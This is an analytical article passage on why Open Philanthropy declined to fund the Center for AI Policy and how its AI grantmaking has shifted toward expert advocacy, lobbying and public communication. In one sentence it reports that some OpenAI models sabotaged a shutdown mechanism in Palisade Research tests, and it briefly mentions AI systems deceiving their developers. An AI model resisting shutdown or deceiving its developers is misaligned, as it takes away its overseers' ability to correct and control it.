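In its email, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy and its success in reaching policymakers. It declined to fund CAIP because it did not think a grant would make enough difference to meet its "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) advocacy groups. It said money for these groups was scarce because the grants were more sensitive and their tax treatment was worse. It added that several advocacy groups were now doing great work and that there were too few donors to fund them all.

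Open Philanthropy also had doubts about CAIP itself. It thought CAIP was good at developing detailed policies, and to some extent at educating policymakers and building early grassroots support, but an ordinary charity could do all of this. It was unsure of CAIP's "political aptitudes". It considered CAIP's lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still not strong enough.

CAIP's legal form therefore counted against it, whatever the quality of its work. But Open Philanthropy did not object to CAIP's demands and treated its early grassroots work as a strength, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of organising the public. However, the email was written to a disappointed applicant, and such emails often soften or omit criticism.

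Other funders' responses make it unlikely that they all turned CAIP down out of fear of radical politics. Longview told CAIP that it was doing good work, but that there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than Longview's donors could fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP wasn't blunt enough. He thought it was conflating the danger of extinction with more ordinary problems, such as unreliable AI in critical systems, and might sacrifice honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe denied this and cited three recent articles in which CAIP had been open about the worst risks. A preference for quiet work can hardly explain MIRI's refusal, since its leaders argue publicly for halting the development of superintelligence.

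### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe gave his own explanation in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts. He argued that the field had plenty of policy ideas but far too few people to promote them to politicians. He measured the imbalance using the public websites of groups working on AI governance in the United States and some information from LinkedIn.

He counted people with titles such as researcher, fellow or policy analyst as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or public engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two. This produced the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates:

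202.5 ÷ 55.75 ≈ 3.6

The ratio depends on whom he counted. He left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected most of them to have to leave the field. Counting them all as advocates would reduce the ratio to about 3.1. He also left out researchers at British institutes and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Including them would probably have raised the ratio. He relied on a "snap judgment" about who worked on AI governance and did not publish his list, so outsiders can't easily check his count.

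Job titles are also a crude guide, because a think tank fellow may spend a lot of time briefing officials. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by assuming that researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as full-time advocates. That gives about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, which is still nearly three to one.

People have since applied the figure more widely than Green-Lowe did. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* uses it for American AI safety as a whole, although he had excluded everyone working on technical safety.

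A former CAIP employee estimated the share of funding rather than jobs, and was 90% confident that between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. Someone familiar with the field suggested 2.5%, which would be about $20 million out of an estimated $800 million a year. The range is wide because funders don't publish every grant.

Even an accurate ratio would not prove that the field had too many researchers. Green-Lowe argued that research is support work, and its value depends on how many people it supports. One surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive, but if only two people are available, both should be building houses. Similarly, a paper comparing policies does little good unless someone turns it into a bill and someone else persuades Congress to pass it. He thought that with fewer than 60 advocates, most good ideas would have nobody to promote them.

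This assumes that the field knows which policies to pursue. If it doesn't, research can be valuable even when there are very few advocates, because it can keep them from winning the wrong policies. Green-Lowe thought the field already knew of at least some policies that would help without doing harm. By 2025, Open Philanthropy's leaders had also become less uncertain.

### Who was choosing the grants?

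Green-Lowe suspected that funders preferred research because most of their staff had been researchers. He looked up the people handling AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He counted someone as a full expert in political advocacy only if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including experience trying to persuade others to adopt a political position, and he gave partial credit for less experience.

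| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear expertise in political advocacy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Borderline | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Some political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

Dividing 19 by 5 gives 3.8 researchers for every advocate. But only one person clearly qualified as an advocate, so most of the five comes from the weights Green-Lowe chose. The ratio could range from 2.2, if all the borderline people were advocates, to 8.6, if they were all researchers. The borderline group also seems to include jobs that Longview had not yet filled. Green-Lowe counted a few recent graduates as researchers and left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous advisers.

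The figure combines five funders, so it doesn't give the ratio at Open Philanthropy, which hired a politics specialist in April 2025, shortly after deciding not to fund CAIP. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. In such a small group, a few hires could change the ratio considerably.

The similar ratios among grantmakers and the people they fund are weak evidence of bias, although a background in research may well affect which proposals a person finds convincing. If most people who understand AI risk are researchers, then most grantmakers and applicants will be researchers too, even if everyone judges fairly. Green-Lowe knew that funders also consulted people in Washington, but he thought many of them were too junior and that grantmakers were not required to follow their advice.

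### Judging without a score sheet

Green-Lowe had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored every application against a written list of criteria. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Anyone could see the scores. The AI safety funders sent CAIP nothing similar. He thought without written scores, grantmakers would come to favour projects they found comfortable, and applicants would not know what to aim for. He would have let staff overrule the scores if they explained why.

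Open Philanthropy published criteria for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks and cost-effectiveness, though it weighed them "holistically", without assigning points. Its investigators had to make a written case for any grant they recommended, but perhaps not for one they turned down. Its decisions may therefore have been more systematic than they appear from its letters to applicants.

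Like some advocates, Apart Research, an AI safety research group, found Open Philanthropy's explanations thin. It said it had been somewhat unlucky with the depth of the reviews and feedback it received, so poor feedback is not a sign of hostility to advocacy. Open Philanthropy also turned down an AI safety communications project from a senior director at the Brookings Institution who had over 15 years' experience as a public advocate. He received no detailed explanation either, so outsiders can't tell whether Open Philanthropy objected to his plan or to public communication in general.

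Much of what grantmakers assess is hard to score. *What's wrong with grantmaking* lists questions about the applicant as well as the proposal, such as how competent the person is and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. One grantmaker feared that published targets would encourage groups to chase numbers, for example by booking hundreds of meetings with unimportant staff. If CAIP spent about $2 million in total, as Green-Lowe implied, each of its 406 meetings cost roughly $5,000, but that figure is useful only if someone knows what the meetings changed. Green-Lowe suggested adding points for quality, which someone would still have to judge.

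One major donor did describe a method to him. It estimated how much good a group's favoured laws would do and then asked how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe didn't see why this would count against CAIP, whose proposals were less likely to pass than modest ones but would do far more good. A calculation with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose that one group raises the chance of passing a modest law, worth 10 units of benefit, by 5 percentage points:

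10 × 0.05 = 0.5 units

Another group promotes a law worth 1,000 units. If it raises the chance of success by one in a thousand, its work is worth 1 unit, twice as much. If it raises the chance by one in ten thousand, its work is worth only 0.1 units. Donors can't tell from any lobbying record which of these small probabilities is right, so they have to rely on their opinion of the team.

CAIP had tried to quantify its impact. In March 2024, Green-Lowe sent a prospective donor a 15-page estimate of how many "microdooms" CAIP had averted. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A fund manager who had once suggested using this unit later told him that such estimates were very difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to make qualitative guesses.

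Green-Lowe also doubted that grantmakers could learn from experience. A malaria funder can check whether fewer people are falling ill, but nobody can observe how much a paper or a meeting reduced the risk from AI. Coefficient Giving's AI staff were more confident in a 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. They wrote that they had made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and had learned from the results and from private information about grantees. They can probably learn which teams keep their promises, but not how much each team reduces the risk. This also weakens Green-Lowe's own case, because he can't be sure that advocacy achieves more than research if nobody can measure results.

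### Reasons to doubt CAIP

Green-Lowe thought funders had given far too much weight to a co-founder's departure in spring 2024, which he attributed mostly to private reasons. But in a fuller account, he said the co-founder had found political change harder than expected and thought CAIP lacked the power to succeed in the time available. A donor could reasonably take those doubts seriously. At least one grantmaker, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, had also worked at CAIP, until February 2024. He told Green-Lowe that CAIP wasn't getting the results he was looking for and that political advocacy in general seemed unpromising.

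The former CAIP employee who estimated advocacy's share of funding also reviewed why CAIP failed. The employee had first assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but several people who knew the funding world mostly blamed CAIP. Its biggest mistake was probably hiring too quickly, which left people in unsuitable jobs and the team short of technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The employee came to give CAIP's mistakes more weight, but still believed that funders held advocacy to too high a standard.

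There is little evidence that CAIP changed policy. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of the bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress and declined to name the offices, saying that would break Washington's norms. He also credited CAIP with making press coverage of AI safety more favourable. Someone who read the employee's review suggested that coverage had instead changed because journalists had begun to focus on the industry's influence. The employee concluded that nobody really knows what CAIP achieved. When a critic complained that its results were hard to verify, Green-Lowe replied that it had sent donors a detailed annual report and would gladly have taken them to meetings.

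After the eight refusals, Green-Lowe appealed to small donors. One commenter urged those donors to be careful, arguing that when every major funder has turned down a well-known group, there is usually a reason, and funders have strong incentives not to publish it. Small donors may then fund the projects that better-informed people have rejected, a problem known as adverse selection. Green-Lowe agreed that offending people or proposing unrealistic policies would be good grounds for refusal, but said no funder had given him details of any such problem.

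Eight refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the funders did not judge independently. Some had listened to third parties, and an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". If several funders asked the same few people, one bad opinion could have led to several refusals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also supported CAIP earlier, so informed funders were not unanimous in rejecting it.

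The commenter also doubted that political advocacy was safe to fund. A poor research grant usually just wastes money, but a clumsy lobbyist can offend congressional staff who have never heard of AI risk, take up time that a better group could have used, or help make the subject partisan. CAIP chose Congress partly because its laws last, but that would also be true of a badly designed law. CAIP tried to limit these risks by working with both parties. Another commenter, who worked in government relations, suspected that press attention to funders had also made some of them nervous.

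### What one refusal can show

Muehlhauser's 2024 post on misconceptions came before Open Philanthropy's decision about CAIP, but it describes how such decisions can mislead outsiders. He warned that most guesses about refusals were wrong and said his team very often declined projects it thought were good or important. The team might have other priorities that quarter, or Open Philanthropy might be the wrong funder. Some policy groups outside the United States, for example, were better off with local donors. He hoped that several funders as large as Good Ventures would eventually work on AI, each with different strengths.

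This is a fair warning, but it also makes a funder's decisions hard to criticise, since only the funder knows the reasons. And a project that suits other donors still needs one of them to fund it, but all seven of the others CAIP asked declined.

A funder that has no objection to advocacy but wants experienced teams with a record of changing laws could make much the same grants as one that dislikes advocacy. In a new field, few advocacy groups will meet that standard, and those it turns down may never get the money to build such a record. Open Philanthropy's email to CAIP reads more like it came from a demanding funder than from one opposed to advocacy, but a single refusal can't show which it was, and its response to stronger advocacy groups is better evidence.

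## How far has it moved into policy advocacy and public communication?

In 2024, the year before it turned down the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), Open Philanthropy gave about $3 million to another group that lobbies Congress on AI. This was one of several grants from 2023 on that went beyond research and training. Most of the known grants paid for experts to persuade officials, and a few paid for journalism or other public communication. None of the recipients is mainly a protest group.

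### The first advocates it backed

Levin gave two examples of advocacy that Open Philanthropy had funded by December 2023: the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, and Samuel Hammond, who works at another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). He valued their record of reaching important audiences and their understanding of the technical problems that policy had to solve. He admitted he didn't know in much detail how their work was going.

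IFP received far more money, but it is hard to tell how much was for AI. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to IFP worth $9,341,660 over three years, and filed them under innovation policy. The largest was $7.8 million in March 2023. Good Ventures' *Institute for Progress — General Support (2023)* lists IFP's subjects as skilled immigration, biosecurity and ways to improve scientific research, and does not mention AI. A search of only the AI grants would therefore miss IFP, one of Levin's two examples.

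Open Philanthropy recommended a smaller grant with a clearer purpose to Hammond's think tank, FAI. It was $552,500 for "policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety". Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* dates this grant to June 2023 and lists a second, for $423,500, in July 2024. An exit grant is a final payment that helps a group adjust to losing a funder. Neither entry gives a reason for ending the support. FAI leans right, and by late 2024 Good Ventures had told staff that it was the wrong funder for some conservative AI advocacy. FAI may have been one of the groups affected, though funders also end support for ordinary reasons.

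Levin also wanted advocates, other things being equal, to avoid making enemies, to keep the issue "somewhat bipartisan", and to stop alienating mainstream AI researchers and people who study bias in AI. He accepted that this would sometimes require giving up too much. A think tank can usually follow this advice more easily than a group whose main activity is protesting outside AI companies.

### A lobbying group that did get money

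Open Philanthropy moved most clearly into advocacy when it recommended $3 million over two years for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which it described as a "nonprofit advocacy organization focused on artificial intelligence". It recommended the same amount for ARI's sister organisation, the Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes "issue promotion" as well as research and education. Both grants were for general support, so the groups could decide how to spend the money.

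ARI's share came through the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Impala, a database of nonprofits, lists one grant to ARI, of $2.9 million from the fund in 2024. Kindora, a similar database, puts the fund's median grant at $200,000, so ARI's grant was about 15 times the median.

ARI's staff had the political experience that CAIP's founders lacked. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION* lists among ARI's lobbyists Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and lawyer for Senator Joe Manchin. In his 2023 reply, Levin said CAIP was doing good work and improving quickly, but had "less of a track record" than the groups Open Philanthropy had already funded.

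Open Philanthropy seems unlikely to have rejected CAIP simply for lobbying. The email to CAIP said other advocacy groups were doing great work, and ARI was probably one of them. But two cases are too few to establish a rule, and staff may also have preferred ARI's policies.

According to Kindora, the Action Fund also gave $3 million to Californians Against Pandemics to support a ballot initiative. This grant is closer to mass advocacy than any of the AI grants above, because campaigners for an initiative have to collect signatures and then win a public vote. It also concerned a catastrophic risk, although most voters had just lived through a pandemic and already knew one could happen.

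### Demonstrations and journalism

Some grants supported work that reaches the public without asking anyone to join a campaign. Palisade Research tests what current AI systems can do, especially in hacking, deception and persuasion. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,680,000 for the organization in June 2024, and Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* lists another $1,843,463 in May 2025.

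Open Philanthropy described Palisade's purpose as understanding the risks, so the grants were officially for research. But Palisade's results are unusually easy to explain to people outside the field, such as politicians and television audiences. In 2025, for example, it reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. Open Philanthropy staff have not said whether they funded Palisade partly because non-experts can understand its results.

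The grants for journalism are easier to classify. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre* records a $288,000 grant in August 2023 for a project that connected journalists with AI safety experts. A month later, Open Philanthropy recommended $999,000 for Training for Good, mostly known for its Tarbell Fellowship. Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship* describes the fellowship as a one-year programme for early-career journalists who want to cover new technologies, especially AI.

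The table classifies the main grants by the kind of work they paid for.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 2023 | $9.3 million | Expert advocacy on many subjects |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 2023 and 2024 | $976,000 | Expert advocacy |
| AI Safety Communications Centre | 2023 | $288,000 | Public communication |
| Training for Good | 2023 | $999,000 | Public communication |
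| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2024 | $3 million | Expert advocacy, including lobbying |
| Palisade Research | 2024 and 2025 | $3.5 million | Research that is useful for public communication |
| SeedAI | 2025 | $1.6 million | Expert policy work |

The last entry comes from Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support*, which mentions policies for testing AI systems. Some other grants are harder to classify. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4,025,729 for general support and described the center's work as research, field-building, and advocacy. In 2025, Open Philanthropy also funded Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group, for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy".

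Two grants to research institutes were each several times larger than the two journalism grants combined. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists $11.5 million over two years for a single think tank. Good Ventures lists $8.3 million over three years for AI work at the Center for a New American Security.

### What could applicants ask for?

Open calls for proposals are useful evidence because they show what staff want before any particular group applies. In a *Request for Proposals* that closed on January 25, 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI governance team invited work on six subjects, including law, international agreements and the policies of AI companies. For five of them, the task was "developing and vetting" ideas. The team wanted policies detailed enough for officials to debate and carry out.

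The capacity-building team has a separate programme, still open, that mainly aims to get more people working on the risks of AI. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications for books, documentaries, YouTube videos, podcasts and local meetup groups.

| Activity | AI governance call (closed) | Capacity-building programme (open) |
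|---|---|---|
| Policy research | The main purpose | Usually a matter for other teams |
| Lobbying for a bill | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Videos, books and podcasts | A publication on AI governance is one example | Invited |
| Local groups | Not mentioned | Invited, mainly for learning and careers |
| Petitions, organising voters or protest | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Neither team forbids lobbying or protest. Both consider projects outside their lists, and the funder's general rules allow it to support projects that involve lobbying. An established advocacy group could also have asked the governance team for general support. But neither call described organising voters as work it would fund.

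The terms of the governance call would also have discouraged most campaigners. The team preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and thought smaller projects should ideally go to other funders. It advised against applications to start new organisations with broad aims, and it offered general support mainly to groups whose plans closely matched their past successes. A volunteer group with a small budget and no victories would have met none of these three criteria, whatever staff thought of its tactics.

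The team also would not consider work that was unlikely to have a major effect on catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children persuade Americans best, so a campaign built on them might have been popular but ineligible for funding.

The capacity-building team's examples show that it prefers balanced public communication. It could imagine funding a documentary about AI systems that deceive their developers, provided it included thoughtful arguments on both sides. It also suggested a book about life before and after transformative AI that would cover more than the bad outcomes. Both are consistent with Karnofsky's 2016 caution about alarming people. A film made to convince viewers that AI development must stop would be a poor fit, even if every claim were accurate.

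### What the public lists leave out

Coefficient Giving's published grant lists are least reliable for political work. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund lists the "vast majority" of its grants. The exceptions are rare cases in which publicity could endanger people or make their work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal environments. A group that lobbies Republicans could easily qualify as an exception now that Trump administration officials have attacked the funder's network, and so could a protest group that doesn't want its opponents to call it a billionaire's front.

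New grants also take time to appear on the lists. They are usually added within a few months, but staff sometimes wait for the grantee to announce the grant first. In mid-2025, the organisation stopped writing a page for most grants, so newer entries often give less detail about what the money is for.

Tax filings provide a partial check because the Action Fund has to report the organisations it supports. This is how databases such as Impala can list the ARI grant. But filings can appear more than a year after a payment, and they don't cover donations that people make directly with their own money on the advice of Coefficient Giving's staff.

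That last route matters more as the number of donors grows. Applicants to the governance call could allow staff to share their proposals with more than 20 other philanthropists worried about AI. Coefficient Giving has told potential donors they could support areas and organisations that Good Ventures is "not well-positioned to support". It estimated that $1 million given to the projects it recommends to them typically does as much good as an extra $2 million to $5 million spent on AI by Good Ventures.

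The organisation was trying to attract donors, so it had an incentive to be optimistic. Still, the estimate implies that Good Ventures won't or can't fully fund some of the best projects the organisation's staff know of. The organisation did not say whether these include public campaigns.

### Did the money follow Muehlhauser's view?

In his comment on Yudkowsky's message, Muehlhauser wanted loud public argument to help overcome a lack of political will, but credited most concrete progress to work behind the scenes. The comment dates from mid-2025 or earlier, since the European Union's code of practice for general AI models was still a draft when he wrote it.

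The two claims are compatible, since public argument may be necessary to make politicians act, while experts are necessary to work out what they should do. Muehlhauser also noted that many of the people behind the quiet successes had come to the subject years earlier through public writing about AI risk. On this account, public writing works slowly, by recruiting the people who later write the rules. The reasoning behind the capacity-building programme is similar. It pays for videos and books partly in the hope that some of the audience will change careers.

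He introduced his examples of quiet progress with "arguably", and it is hard to know who deserves credit for that progress. Many supporters of export controls were worried about China, not an AI catastrophe, and companies might not have written safety policies without public concern. A funder also knows its own grantees' work best, so it may notice their contribution more than that of a protest it wasn't involved in.

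He gave three reasons why public argument could have only a limited effect at the time: the evidence about the risks was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy, and its failures had killed few people. These are also reasons to expect public argument to become more powerful as AI advances, so someone who accepted them in 2025 could consistently support a public campaign a few years later.

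So far, most of the funding has gone to work that fits his second claim. The largest grant publicly linked to him since then is a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which he recommended with a colleague, Catherine Brewer. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation's president, Emily Oehlsen, called Epoch "a public source of truth" on AI progress. Better data could help with the unclear evidence that Muehlhauser complained about, and campaigners can use it too, but it would build political will only indirectly.

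He was expressing a personal view, not promising to fund loud arguments. Yudkowsky's supporters could have welcomed the encouragement and still been right not to expect money.

### The expansion in 2026

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown quickly. Oehlsen reported that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. She expected the total to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. She did not give a separate figure for policy advocacy or communication, so outsiders can't tell whether their share rose or fell.

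Her examples were mostly research. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation, led by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, that will work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Together with the Epoch grant, these come to nearly $300 million, about 50 times the combined grants to ARI and its sister organisation.

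The Resolution grant weakens the idea that campaign groups haven't received grants because they are too new, since Resolution is also new. But Resolution had a well-known founder with a long record in the field, and the Rikers campaign similarly had experienced leaders. Coefficient Giving would presumably want the same from the founder of a campaign, and few people have a record of winning public campaigns on AI.

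Staff can also approve grants faster, because a typical grant now needs sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. A new institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety got approval for an initial $10 million within 12 days of the first conversation. The faster process should make it easier for an enthusiastic staff member to back something unusual, although Oehlsen wrote that it saved the most time on grants that were clearly good enough.

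Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also invites founders to start new groups that will create the "research, technologies, and institutions" the world needs to handle AI. It compares these to the bodies that certify aircraft, regulate medical trials and audit banks. It does not mention campaigns. Its examples are all expert institutions, though the public often demanded such bodies after a disaster.

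The bigger change is in who chooses the policy grants. In March 2026, the organisation hired a former adviser to Congressman Ted Lieu, according to Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran*. In July, it put Caleb Watney in charge of its work on US AI policy, including grants to advocacy groups. Watney co-founded and led IFP, one of the first such groups that Open Philanthropy funded. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says that Muehlhauser helped to recruit him and now concentrates on AI governance and international policy.

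These appointments partly address Green-Lowe's complaint that grantmakers knew too little about politics, but they don't necessarily help people who want to mobilise the public. Watney described philanthropy's role as providing "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room". This clearly describes expert advocacy, and it suggests that he considers a shortage of capable institutions more urgent than a shortage of public pressure.

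### Where the line stands now

Open Philanthropy is clearly willing to fund expert advocacy, including lobbying by a 501(c)(4) group with experienced staff. It is also willing to fund public communication, as long as it informs people carefully.

Coefficient Giving has begun to do some of this communication itself. In May 2026, it published *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld 2026), which the deputy director of its catastrophic risk work had written to his family and friends. It shared the letter because it thought "more people should be having these kinds of conversations". Later that year, it announced that it had started a Substack newsletter, where staff write about AI and its other causes. Ten years earlier, its leaders had worried that publicity would do harm, though Rosenfeld's letter to people who already knew and trusted him used the method that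 Karnofsky recommended in 2023.

Open Philanthropy has moved only partway towards funding grassroots organising. It counted CAIP's early work with volunteers in CAIP's favour, and its capacity-building team will pay for local groups that meet to learn about AI. But it did not invite groups that organise people to pressure politicians in either funding call. It has moved even less towards funding protest. Staff have praised a protest, but Open Philanthropy has not asked for protests in any public call, and none of its known advocacy grants pays for one. It has not published a rule against either activity.

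Critics still think it has moved too slowly. One argued that anyone who sees a real chance of transformative AI within five years should not put nearly all their money into research. The critic wrote that donors worried about such a short timeline have to choose between radical groups like PauseAI and work that is unlikely to matter soon enough, with "little in between". Groups such as ARI fill part of that gap, but the criticism has become harder to dismiss now that Oehlsen herself thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years.

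Critics can also point to Berger's own history. In his March 2026 letter, Berger, Coefficient Giving's CEO, recalled that in the early 2010s many academics blamed zoning rules for high housing costs, but there were almost no organisers or advocates to make politicians care. A few small grants to such people made his organisation the largest funder of the new movement. AI safety arguably also has many researchers and few organisers. The comparison is imperfect because the academics largely agreed on how housing policy should change.

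Conservative critics think the organisation already has too much influence. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* examined its links to the Biden administration. Ben Buchanan, who advised the president on AI, replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and his senior staff. The article also reported that Moskovitz had transferred his stake in Anthropic, worth roughly $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from it personally, but his charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

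### What caused the change?

The timing of the first FAI grant for AI advocacy fits a change in the political situation. The grant came seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when officials who had ignored AI wanted advice on it. Levin said at the end of 2023 that it had taken time to get enough staff to understand these opportunities, which suggests that they arose before the organisation was ready for them. The IFP grants fit less well. Open Philanthropy first supported IFP in October 2021, for work mostly on other subjects.

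Open Philanthropy's reasoning had also changed. In 2020, it was willing to fund advocacy only for the few goals its staff had come to believe in. By 2025, its leaders thought governments had many useful options. This can explain why it became more willing to pay people to argue for AI rules, but not why those people were nearly always experts talking to officials, since a public campaign could argue for the same rules.

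More recently, staff have changed their minds about how soon very capable AI could arrive. Oehlsen gave this as a main reason for spending faster, and mentioned AI systems that write software and the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue. Berger wrote in March that people who expected very capable AI soon had predicted events much more accurately than he had. Levin had accepted in 2024 that a very short timeline would favour bolder demands. Coefficient Giving's leaders now take that possibility seriously, and a team under Claire Zabel is planning for it. So far they have announced larger and faster grants, mostly for research and new institutions. Berger also insisted that the organisation has no "single theory of change" for AI and is spreading its bets, but it has not announced a bet on mass mobilisation.

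New donors probably explain less of the change. They may have paid for conservative advocacy that Good Ventures turned down, but the best-documented advocacy grants came from Good Ventures or the Action Fund, before other donors gave large sums. New donors do affect the organisation's plans. Oehlsen expects a wave of new money for AI safety and wants groups to be ready to use it, because hiring takes time. If the new donors are less worried about controversy than Good Ventures, they could pay for campaigns without it. Jaan Tallinn already wants his money to support efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits and off-switches.

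A better supply of applicants may also have helped. ARI and Palisade were both young when they got their grants, so Open Philanthropy could not have funded them in 2020. But good applications can't be the full explanation in 2026. The governance team was pleased with the applications it had funded, yet it closed its call so that staff could spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. A campaign group's chances of future funding may therefore depend less on its application than on whether Watney's new team sees the lack of public pressure as a gap.
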